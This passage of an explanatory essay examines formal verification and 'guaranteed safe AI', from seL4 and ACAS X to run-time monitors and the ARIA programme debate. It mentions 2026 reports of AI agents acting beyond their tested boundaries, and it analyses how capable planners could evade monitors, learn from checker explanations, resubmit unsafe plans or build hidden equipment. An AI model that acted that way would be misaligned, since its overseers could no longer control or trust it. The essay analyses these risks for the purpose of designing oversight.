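- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could travel.

The team knows that the last assumption is false, because the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. It publishes the list so that reviewers can focus on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The list is now shorter on supported processors, where an automatic tool checks the compiler's output. The proof there no longer assumes that the compiler is free of the kind of bugs Csmith finds.

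A list of assumptions can include only those that people have noticed. seL4's team acknowledges a version of this problem in its treatment of virtual memory, the mechanism that keeps programs out of one another's data. The proof there requires certain conditions, which people had to identify. The proof software can check each condition but can't confirm that the team identified them all.

The team also warns that the proof doesn't apply if a cosmic ray changes the contents of memory. Cosmic rays arrive at random, so an engineer can estimate how often this will happen. Some memory chips have a related weakness called *Rowhammer*, in which heavy use of one row of memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring rows. A planner's search can't make cosmic rays more common, but it could select a pattern of memory use that triggers Rowhammer. An average error rate measured on ordinary programs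 would then be misleading, just as records of slow valve closures were for the water tank.

Timing leaks arise because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When two programs share a cache, delays in one can reveal which parts of memory the other has used. *Time Protection*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calls this "the last, fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems". The group's remedy gives programs separate parts of the larger cache, clears the smaller ones when the processor switches between programs, and makes each switch take a fixed time. Researchers have built this into versions of seL4 and tested it, but proving that it works is taking longer.

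*Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, September 2026) explains why. The team originally planned to extend the kernel's abstract model with only a record of the memory addresses that the kernel touches. That record changes in more than 125 places, and many existing proofs relied on nothing changing there. Even after the team had made some repairs, the addition still caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs.

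The figure is a rare measurement of how much work it takes to add a missing variable to a large verified system. The team had to repair old proofs about other properties as well as prove something new about timing. Some of the repairs may be routine, and a broken proof doesn't mean the kernel is unsafe. Software that rebuilt the proofs automatically would reduce the human work, but it would still have to recheck everything the new variable might affect.

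### AI agents outside their test boundaries

People using testing tools found the faults described so far. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had acted beyond the boundaries the developers had assumed in testing. These incidents involved assumptions about the agents' surroundings that turned out to be wrong once a capable system was acting in them. They weren't false passes by a verifier, because the developers hadn't formally proved that the boundaries would hold.

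### Failures without a denominator

A sound proof rules out violations inside its model, so we should expect the failures of verified systems to fall mostly outside their models. The long searches that found so few bugs in the verified parts are more informative, because they give good reason to think that developers can rely on proofs for whatever the proofs cover.

It is much harder to estimate how often omissions defeat a verified system. WPA2 became a well-known case because someone broke it. People who attack a verified system and fail seldom publish the attempt, and nobody counts the attacks that a proof prevented, so the cases show that serious omissions occur but don't give a failure rate. They also don't show whether the rate rises with the skill of the people searching for omissions, because none of the studies compared stronger searchers with weaker ones.

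Developers can direct the same kind of search at their own assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the specification, the tools and the connecting code, but not for the verified code itself. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs the team had found, but they were designed after those bugs were known, so they would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones. One of the three bugs they miss is the stack-memory crash. To detect it, a tester would first have to suspect that memory might run out, and then measure how much the verified code uses.

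## Engineering cases that keep the model small

Engineers usually limit what a system can do, approve its plans for short periods, or watch for signs that the model no longer fits, rather than try to prove that the model includes everything that matters. A small model can then be good enough. All of these methods make the system somewhat less useful, and a more capable planner undermines some of them much more than others.

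### A short list of permitted actions

The water tank's model has to include pressure only because the valve can close quickly. If the valve always takes at least a second to close, the surge stays near 0.4 bar, far below the pipe's 16-bar rating, and the modeller can leave pressure out. Each fill then takes about half a second longer than with instant closure.

The planner must be unable to override the cap. If the cap is only an instruction to the planner, or a software setting it can edit, a planner rewarded for speed has an incentive to bypass it. A mechanical damper on the valve slows every closure, whatever the command. The damper doesn't stop the planner from switching off a pump, so the owner should also list the few commands the planner may give and build the equipment to ignore all others.

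Even a list of sixteen commands allows about a trillion sequences of ten, and commands that are safe one at a time may be dangerous in combination. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues) describes a controller that picks from a dictionary of control sequences and interleaves them as its priorities change. The safety guarantee covers those choices for an unlimited time, as long as the model's assumptions hold. With such a proof, a stronger search within the dictionary adds no risk within the model. But the restriction gives up more as planners improve, because a better planner could have found more useful plans outside the dictionary.

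### A flight model for collision avoidance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) also uses a short list of actions. It issues instructions to change or hold vertical speed, but never to turn. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed a system from the 1970s. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

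The advice comes from a table of scores. The designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. They computed which of 16 advisories, or no advisory, had the best expected score in each situation. The table therefore comes from optimising inside a simplified model, much like a planner's highest-scoring plan.

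Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the table against a second model that they built independently. It leaves out weather, engines and sensor errors, and rests on a few assumptions:

- Both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed.
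- The pilot starts to follow an advisory within a set delay, and until then may accelerate up or down within a set limit.
- The pilot then accelerates vertically at no less than a set rate, usually a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised speed.

From these assumptions they worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near collision. Suppose an aircraft in level flight meets an intruder head-on at the same altitude, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute (25 ft per second) or more. A pilot who reacts at once reaches the minimum climb speed in about 3 seconds, and after that the aircraft has gained 25t − 39 ft, where t is the number of seconds since the advisory. It must gain 100 ft before the horizontal gap shrinks to 500 ft, which takes 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800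 ft per second, the advisory is safe from about 4,900 ft away. Climbing faster only adds clearance, so the slowest permitted climb determines the edge of the region.

Allowing for human behaviour makes the region much smaller. Suppose the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond and might push the nose down in the meantime, so that the aircraft accelerates downwards at a third of gravity. It could then be 48 ft lower and descending at 32 ft per second when the climb begins. It now needs 17 seconds, and the safe distance grows to about 14,000 ft.

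Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision can happen in the model if every advisory respects its safe region. The proof covers any number of advisories over an unlimited time. It treats quantities such as the closing speed and the acceleration as symbols, so engineers can change their values without a new proof. The original formula for the region referred to every future moment, which made it slow to evaluate, so the team wrote a second formula that needs only arithmetic on the current state and proved the two equivalent.

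### What the real tables contained

A computer can use the arithmetic formula to check each entry in the ACAS X table without simulating any flights. The table has 648,591,384,375 entries, one for each combination of seven quantities such as altitude difference and closing speed. Checking them took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), reported that 97.7% of the table's entries were "safe or unresolvable", assuming a 3-second delay. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion entries, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the check but another advisory would have passed.

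The 97.7% is less reassuring than it looks, because "unresolvable" covers situations in which the team could not prove any advisory safe. The 2016 paper reports the two groups separately, but only for the roughly 196 billion entries where the system had previously told the pilot that no action was needed. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, 85% to 87% of those entries were provably safe, about 8% were counterexamples, and 5% to 7% were unresolvable. In some of the unresolvable cases, the two aircraft were already too close for any manoeuvre to work.

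In one counterexample, following the table's advice brings two aircraft closer together. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. Without the advice, they would pass about 1,000 ft apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes 67 ft below it. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the table's poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the designers began to improve. The designers had already found a similar case by simulation, so the formal check was not the only way to find this kind of error.

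The check itself has large gaps. It covered only the table's entries. Between entries, ACAS X blends the scores of the neighbouring ones, and the blend can favour an advisory that is not the best choice at any of them. The check also assumed perfect sensors and ignored score adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

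The most important simplification is the assumption that the intruder flies straight, since pilots who see another aircraft coming may turn or climb. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces this assumption with a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, and may do so badly. The paper still has to cap the intruder's vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that manoeuvres better. Its theorem shows only that some safe response exists, which the pilot then has to find, whereas the earlier theorem covers every response that complies with the advisory.

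### Approving a little at a time

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were harmless. The first safe regions require that an advisory remain safe if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. When the team ran some of the counterexamples through the full system, the system corrected many of them with a later advisory. The team therefore defined a *safeable* advisory as one that the pilot can follow for a few seconds and still have at least one further advisory that is safe from then on.

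Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this principle when they suggest approving plans for shorter periods. The table below shows its effect when the pilot may accelerate at up to 0.5 g before responding.

| Seconds until pilot follows first / second advisory | Counterexamples if each advisory must be safe forever | Counterexamples if a later correction is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 15.45 billion | 399 million |
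| 1 / 2 | 15.01 billion | 164 million |
| 3 / 5 | 15.18 billion | 669 million |
| 5 / 7 | 15.33 billion | 899 million |

The number of counterexamples fell by a factor of 17 to 92. The true improvement may be larger, because the middle column covers only the 196 billion entries described above and the last column seems to cover the whole table.

The requirement for a safe next step is essential. In one of the 2015 counterexamples, two aircraft are 17,500 ft apart and closing at 2,350 ft per second, which leaves about 7 seconds. The table gives no advice for one more second, and the pilot then needs 3 seconds to respond. No near collision occurs during that second, but by its end the pilot can no longer avoid one. A verifier that checked only one second ahead would have approved the delay.

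Short approvals slow and interrupt the work, because the planner has to stop and wait for a new check before continuing. They also rule out plans with a long stretch that nobody can safely interrupt, such as surgery or a rocket launch.

A stronger planner can use up the margin in every period, but if each period must end with a proven way out, the proof still holds in the model. But small risks still add up over many approvals, as they do over the steps of a long plan. Slow damage can also pass every check unless the model carries accumulated wear from one period to the next. For example, thousands of hard valve closures may gradually weaken a pipe.

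### Monitors and backup controllers

A new observation corrects the model's current state but not the model itself. The outer refinement loop also needs a way to detect that the model is wrong, which a run-time monitor can provide. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that people can monitor while the system runs, and ARIA's revised programme includes such checks as an extra layer of defence. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain conditions, which has to keep checking that visibility and sensor quality are still within them.

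In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how to produce a monitor from the same model used in the safety proof. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the method takes one cycle of the model and derives a formula about two consecutive observations. The formula holds only if the model could have moved from the first observation to the second. As long as it holds, the proof about the model applies to the real run.

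The tank gives a simple version. Suppose the model allows an open valve to raise the water by some amount between 1.8 and 2.0 cm each second. The condition "there is a permitted inflow that explains the change" reduces to

1.8 ≤ new level − old level ≤ 2.0

which a small program can check every second. A rise of only 1 cm would show that something is wrong, such as a leak or a faulty sensor.

Sensor error makes this harder. If each reading may be off by 0.5 cm, the monitor has to accept any apparent rise from 0.8 to 3.0 cm to avoid false alarms. A leak that drains water as fast as it arrives could then go unnoticed for a second, because the readings could still show a rise of up to 1 cm. Waiting longer makes the monitor more sensitive. Over ten seconds the sensor error matters less, and any leak above 0.4 cm per second is certain to show. Turning the formula into software also takes care,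 since *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that these formulas use exact real numbers, which computers can't generally calculate with directly.

When a monitor finds a mismatch, something has to take over. In the *Simplex* design, a complicated controller does the normal work, and a simple, trusted one takes over when the system nears a limit. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors work similarly, but they have correctness proofs and check the whole model as well as the controller's decisions.

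The backup must start closing the valve before the water reaches the 100 cm limit. Suppose the tank's level rises by 2 cm per second, the monitor reads it once a second, and the backup closes the valve over one second. The water can rise 2 cm before the next reading and another 1 cm while the valve closes, so the backup must take over whenever a reading exceeds 97 cm. A slower valve protects the pipe, but if it takes ten seconds to close, the water rises 10 cm during the closure and the threshold falls to 88 cm, which leaves more of the tank unused.

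None of this would protect the pipe from a sudden closure, because a monitor built from the level-only model checks only the water level. Even a pressure monitor taking one reading per second would be too slow, since the surge travels the length of the pipe in a sixtieth of a second.

Monitors are good at catching ordinary faults, such as wear and failed sensors, which don't depend on the planner's skill. They are weaker against a capable planner, because a planner that searches widely is more likely to find plans whose side effects no sensor records, and one that can predict the monitor's behaviour could choose such plans deliberately.

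Checking commands before they are carried out avoids the delay. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to build their safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could penalise unsafe advisories during the original optimisation, lower their scores in flight, or check the final advisory and replace it if it fails. The last option needs an extra component, but it is the only one in which the restriction holds whatever the scores. In the other two, a high enough score elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. Replacement works only where a safe advisory exists, and the check still depends on the flight model.

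### Parts that make promises to each other

Engineers can also divide a system into parts and write down what each part assumes about the others. In ACAS X, the proof assumes that advisories respect the safe regions, and the table check tests whether they do. When the designers change the table, they have to repeat only the check.

The proof can also be easier to reuse. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) carries the safety proof of the first ACAS X model over from the slow formula to the arithmetic one, without proving the whole system safe again. This worked because the two formulas describe the same region. Adding a timing record to seL4, by contrast, introduced something new and broke hundreds of proofs. Dividing the proof into parts has also helped with more complicated flight paths. *Case Study*, a web page on verified aircraft manoeuvres, describes such a proof for a roundabout manoeuvre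 in which aircraft follow curved paths to avoid each other.

As with WPA2, someone has to check that each part meets the assumptions made about it elsewhere in the system. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 after the earlier collision-avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A pilot can't follow both, so a proof that assumes the pilot follows the on-board system doesn't cover that situation.

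Treating the parts of a system as independent usually requires a safety margin at every boundary between them. Suppose four tanks share the 20-metre supply pipe, and each valve takes a tenth of a second to close. If stopping the flow to one tank causes a safe surge of about 4 bar, closing all four valves together causes about 16 bar, which is the pipe's limit. The owner could allow each tank a quarter of the permitted surge, but each valve would then have to close slowly even when the others are idle.

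A planner with a weak search may never close all four valves at once, but one that coordinates the tanks to save time probably will. Splitting a system therefore works with a stronger planner only if the promises cover everything the parts share, including the supply pipe, and someone outside the planner enforces them.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

If detailed simulation is slow, engineers can save it for plans that pass a quick check. Suppose checking a plan's water levels takes a second and simulating its pressure takes an hour. If the quick check rejects 950 plans out of 1,000, the batch takes about 50 hours instead of 1,000. The simulation would also catch a sudden valve closure that the quick check misses.

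The quick check saves simulator runs only if the planner submits bad plans. A more capable planner learns to satisfy the quick check, so more of its plans go on to the simulator. If all 1,000 pass, the quick check saves nothing. The owner can cap the number of simulations, but this means refusing plans that might have been safe. The simulator also has its own omissions, and if the planner keeps revising its plans based on the simulator's results, the search will start to select for plans that pass because of those omissions as well.

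A check that takes little computation can also show where a proof is needed. The slides for *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* describe a test on a network with only two layers of 16 units. The team divided the possible encounters into 23.2 million cubes by altitude difference, vertical speed and time until the aircraft would be in horizontal conflict. An approximate calculation, which erred toward including too many cubes, found that only 185,000 (less than 1%) could be critical, so the team could safely skip the rest.

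The verifier, the computationally intensive step, was less successful and proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, about 12%. Some of the others may also be safe, since the method used rough bounds on the network's output. The filter removed over 99% of the work, but the hard part remained. If stronger planners steer towards critical situations because the best scores are there, a larger share of plans will need the verifier.

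### Plans from language models

Language models can write the plan, the world model and the safety specification, so a developer may be tempted to let one system do all three. Delgrange outlines a loop for an agent that enters unfamiliar surroundings:

1. A language model turns instructions and early observations into a formal specification.
2. It writes a program in a modelling language such as PRISM, which describes systems with random events. This program is the world model.
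3. A model checker, such as Storm, tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. The language model revises the program or breaks the task into smaller ones.
5. The agent carries out one small task, gathers new observations and starts again.

If a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, for example, the language model would update the specification and the program, and the robot would plan another route. The loop combines short approvals with a world model that covers only the current surroundings. Delgrange proposes it as a research direction and gives no figures for accuracy, delay or refused tasks. Delgrange also acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

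The more serious difficulty is that a language model that writes both the plan and the world model used to judge it may make the same mistake in both. Wang and colleagues note that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. The ACAS X check benefited from such independence because its flight model didn't share the table's timing estimates. A developer could have people or a different system write the rules and finalize them before the planner sees the task. People would still have to read those rules closely because, as Ammann observes, once AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions.

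A checker's success rate on single plans can also be misleading. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 plans, of which 20 are unsafe, and a checker stops 95% of the unsafe plans and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones. One unsafe plan gets through, and the checker refuses 117 plans, 98 of which are safe. At ten seconds per check, checking the batch adds nearly three hours.

An agent may rewrite each rejected plan and try again. If every unsafe version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the agent has a better than even chance of getting one approved within 14 attempts. Stopping after three attempts keeps that chance to about 14%. If wrong refusals were also independent, this limit would block only one safe task in a thousand. Real attempts won't be independent, though, especially if the checker explains its refusals. An agent can use those explanations to repair a plan that is nearly safe,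 but a more capable agent can also use them to find out what the checker misses.

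## What proponents and critics infer for general AI

The evidence from tanks, device drivers and aircraft covers systems with limited jobs, not a general-purpose AI whose plans could affect hospitals, markets or politics. Proponents and critics therefore have to reason from these smaller cases. Their arguments are weaker evidence than a theorem or a measurement, because one doubtful step can undermine the conclusion.

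### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle. One of their three replies is that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, so the verifier's guarantee is weaker where the modellers are unsure.

A cautious world model keeps the guarantee valid, but the verifier may reject too many plans for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose a chaotic process doubles any error every minute. An uncertainty of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 minutes, and the verifier then has to reject any plan that depends on where the process ends up. A commenter on the forum page for Dalrymple and colleagues' paper similarly argues that if a cautious world model can't tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, nobody can run any code. The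 commenter thinks a model that could tell them apart would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks.

The reply also covers only uncertainty the modeller has thought of. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, explains an earlier, more ambitious plan of his. That plan uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning that keeps a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Kolly and Segerie accept that this helps with known hazards whose probability nobody can estimate, but not with hazards nobody has considered.

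Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, adds in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that outsiders can then criticise those assumptions. This answers anyone who rejects world models merely because they involve assumptions.

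Dalrymple and colleagues go further, suggesting that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. That doesn't follow, because some methods require much weaker assumptions than others. For example, a damper on the water tank's valve protects the pipe even if the owner doesn't understand pressure waves.

### Does a dangerous planner prove that a usable model exists?

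Their remaining reply carries the most weight. It has four steps, one of them unstated:

1. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans with high reliability.
2. An AI can only do that if it predicts the world accurately.
3. Accurate world models are therefore possible.
4. People can therefore build a world model that is accurate enough for a verifier.

Step 1 leaves out accidents. The tank's planner burst the pipe because its model was wrong, so an AI can be dangerous without predicting the world well.

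Step 2 is also doubtful, because an AI can succeed by noticing and correcting its mistakes. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each attempt at a step works 90% of the time. Without retries, the whole plan succeeds about once in 40,000 tries. With up to three attempts at each step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the AI's predictions are no better. A verifier can't rely on retries in the same way, because a failed attempt may itself be the accident.

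Even an AI with excellent predictions may not predict what the verifier needs. It has to foresee whatever affects its goal, but a harmful side effect may not affect that goal. It can also choose plans that avoid situations it finds hard to predict. The verifier could refuse plans that enter those situations, but only if it can identify them with its own model.

The largest gap lies between steps 3 and 4. An accurate model might exist only as billions of numbers inside the planner, which people couldn't read to check whether the model includes pressure. The verifier could test the model on many examples, but that wouldn't be a proof. If each run took a lot of computation, testing would also be slow, and the commenter who doubts the framework thinks proofs about such a model would probably be unworkable. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that an accurate model of a person could be readable.

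In the podcast, Ammann treats the verifier's world model as separate from anything the AI has learned internally, so that people can audit it. This is sensible, but it means the planner's success doesn't show that the separate model will be accurate.

Proponents disagree about whether people could turn a learned model into one they can understand. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which software studied a neural network that had learned to add, wrote Python code for the same method, and proved the code correct for all numbers. Addition has a short, exact rule, but the behavior of a patient or a crowd may not. In his earlier plan, Dalrymple assumed that nobody would be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary AI this way. According to Kolly and Segerie, he thought building an understandable world model piece by piece would be easier.

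Dalrymple and colleagues support that approach by noting that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A readable world model may likewise be easier to produce than a readable planner. But a hospital, unlike chess, has no complete rulebook. Short rules also don't guarantee a short proof, as nobody has proved whether White can force a win in chess.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Young reports work in progress proving that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest cases, and a separate verifier that may refuse hard plans doesn't have to solve every case.

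### How much does the model have to predict?

A defender of the framework replies to the sceptical commenter on its forum page that the world model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, for the range of outputs the AI might produce. It doesn't have to match the AI's knowledge. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, given some assumptions, without modelling its users.

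The sceptic replies that any number of other variables may affect the ones in the specification, so predicting a few may be as hard as predicting them all. Conventional tools can already check bridges and cryptography, so the sceptic also asks for an example of something people could check only with a new kind of world model. The defender suggests a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Developers might use it to check the output of a drug-design AI, even if that AI knew many things the model left out. The defender thinks AI tools could plausibly help build such a model before long, but agrees that some complex safety properties would need a very capable world model.

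Both sides' examples hold for the cases they describe. A specification about a bridge's strength lets the world model leave out most of the world, but one about harm to a person usually doesn't, because a person can be harmed in so many ways.

### Landers, viruses and database servers

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software for internal faults, but this didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

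This shows that engineers usually try to prove little, but they may be able to prove more. The ACAS X proof, for example, covers aircraft motion as well as code, though it holds only under its flight model's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise define their guarantee relative to a world model, so part of the dispute is about how much "guaranteed" implies.

Dickson's biological examples are harder to answer. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take nearly a billion billion times as much computation, even if each were as simple as that one.

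Dickson adds that the simulation would need detailed data about its starting point. Researchers at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson says that Dalrymple and colleagues mention this difficulty in a footnote without proposing a solution, but they do propose inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing for a wide range of uncertainty. A wide enough range could make the verifier reject almost every plan, as with the warehouse worker who might walk anywhere.

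A commenter on Dickson's article objects that nobody needs to simulate a body, because the framework was meant to check narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. This fairly describes one of the framework's examples, but in another, an AI has to verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. Checking a list of known pathogens is feasible, but a planner could still find a harmful sequence that isn't on it. Checking every sequence for harm would close that gap, but nobody knows how to do it.

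In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, says the broader task would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The number is rhetorical, but biologists do lack the knowledge the task requires. An owner could avoid needing that knowledge by allowing only sequences already known to be harmless, but this would rule out most new medicines.

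Dickson also doubts that AI will close the gap in time. He accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it can build the models or collect the data. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that scientists were already translating parts of physics and chemistry into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He also argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that engineers often can't derive large-scale behaviour from basic physics, so they measure it and overbuild their machines to suppress effects they can't model. This practice is a stronger argument for keeping a safety margin than for relying on a complete model.

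Another objection in the same thread concerns harm to systems outside the model. Suppose an AI writes a program that exchanges ordinary-looking messages with other computers, and a particular sequence of those messages triggers an unknown bug in a database server. To prove that the program will never trigger such a bug, the verifier would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact.

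Omohundro's main proposal avoids this problem by proving properties of the server instead. If its designers can prove that the server behaves correctly whatever messages it receives, they don't need to predict which messages an AI will send. A stronger planner then gains nothing from searching more widely, as long as it attacks only through messages and the model of the server is accurate. This seems to be the proponents' best answer to growing planner capability.

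This approach is limited because someone has to protect each system in this way. Another commenter noted that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and expected the years before everything was protected to be the most dangerous.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this among the open problems in the 2026 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

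### Dalrymple's larger plan

The plan that Kolly and Segerie describe would have used AI systems close to human level to build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would train another AI inside the simulation, prove that it avoided catastrophes there, and then let it act in the world. Kolly and Segerie list four hypotheses behind the plan: that people can make the simulation accurate enough, that they can find requirements that rule out unacceptable behaviour, that a verifier can prove how well an AI will meet those requirements, and that training can produce AIs that pursue their goals only for a limited time. Dalrymple thought the simulation would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

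Kolly and Segerie object that no computer could simulate even one room molecule by molecule. The plan addresses this by using different levels of detail, including chemistry only when needed, such as when a robot in the room is doing a chemistry experiment. Refinement by counterexample could choose the level of detail automatically, but only if the detailed model already contains the chemistry.

Critics also question whether a model could cover enough of science. Dalrymple answers that a cautious AI wouldn't need advanced physics, because the verifier would stop it from interfering with physics experiments. He also argues that simple limits can replace detailed knowledge. For example, keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects people's hearing without requiring any understanding of music. But that limit protects only hearing, and a quiet recording could still contain instructions that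 lead a nurse to give the wrong dose.

Kolly and Segerie report that the best verification methods could handle about a hundred artificial neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. That is rapid progress, but neuron counts don't measure how complicated the AI's surroundings are. They also say that checks on AI agents still worked only in simple environments, and they weren't sure this could change within a few years.

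A later reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* doubted that anyone could use the plan to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer regarded as a minimum for useful AI. The reviewer wanted small prototypes to test the doubtful steps early. Another reviewer regretted that, after two years, nobody had built even the toy version that had been proposed, based on the video game Super Mario. Without prototypes, the method's supporters have little except argument to offer, though the lack of prototypes doesn't show that the method fails.

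### What Britain's programme changed

ARIA's programme could have supplied some of that evidence. It had planned to fund a team to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, and then to test the whole approach on "cyber-physical" systems, in which software interacts with physical equipment or operations. It dropped the machine-learning phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work to mathematical and software tools.

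It later made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications and cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical projects, though first-round projects were to continue to their planned end. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This groundwork doesn't yet test whether verified plans stay safe in a real supply chain.

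ARIA and its staff gave several reasons for the changes:

- AI had advanced faster than they expected. The website of the programme, which Ammann now directs, adds that this had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use equally powerful AI without one.
- Ammann's thesis explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.
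- Dalrymple said that work on information technology produces feedback much faster, which mattered more if AI was going to change society sooner.

These reasons don't imply that detailed modelling of physical systems had failed, but the changes aren't evidence that it works either, because ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested it more widely.

The 2026 thesis keeps the physical aim but postpones it. Ammann still wants tools that can describe continuous motion, chance and unpredictable choices in one framework. As those tools mature, the programme is intended to move from software to energy, transport, industrial processes and medical devices. Possible applications also include water and wastewater operations and robots working around people. The programme ends in late 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another round of funding for applications that year.

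The thesis suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker goal, because a consistent model can still leave out something important. The tank model without pressure was consistent, but it failed to predict that the pipe would burst.

Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She also notes that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Like Omohundro's proposal, it protects the target without needing to predict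 the attacker. Success would show that AI can make large proofs practical, but it would be weaker evidence about biology or politics, because software developers already have the code they need to model.

### Which tasks can people confine?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ben Goldhaber, another of the framework's authors, says in the podcast that its guarantees apply to a narrow area, such as power infrastructure. Dickson expects verification to keep improving software, cars and drones. They disagree about whether the tasks with the highest stakes will fit inside areas like these.

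Dalrymple and colleagues give examples on both sides of this line. When an AI translates code between programming languages, people can write down nearly everything that matters, but when an AI designs ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems, nobody can list every harm its plans might cause. Dickson argues that the most serious threats all eventually involve people and other complex surroundings, which would rule out strong guarantees against most of them.

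The two kinds of task can be close together, as in medicine. An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Engineers can list its main hazards, such as too high a flow or air in the line, and stop an AI controller from exceeding fixed limits. If an AI designs the drug itself, the hazards depend on how the molecule behaves in a human body, which nobody can yet model in enough detail. The framework's defenders hope that AI will help build such a model soon enough to be useful. Dickson expects that help to come only with superintelligence, if at all, which he thinks will be too late.
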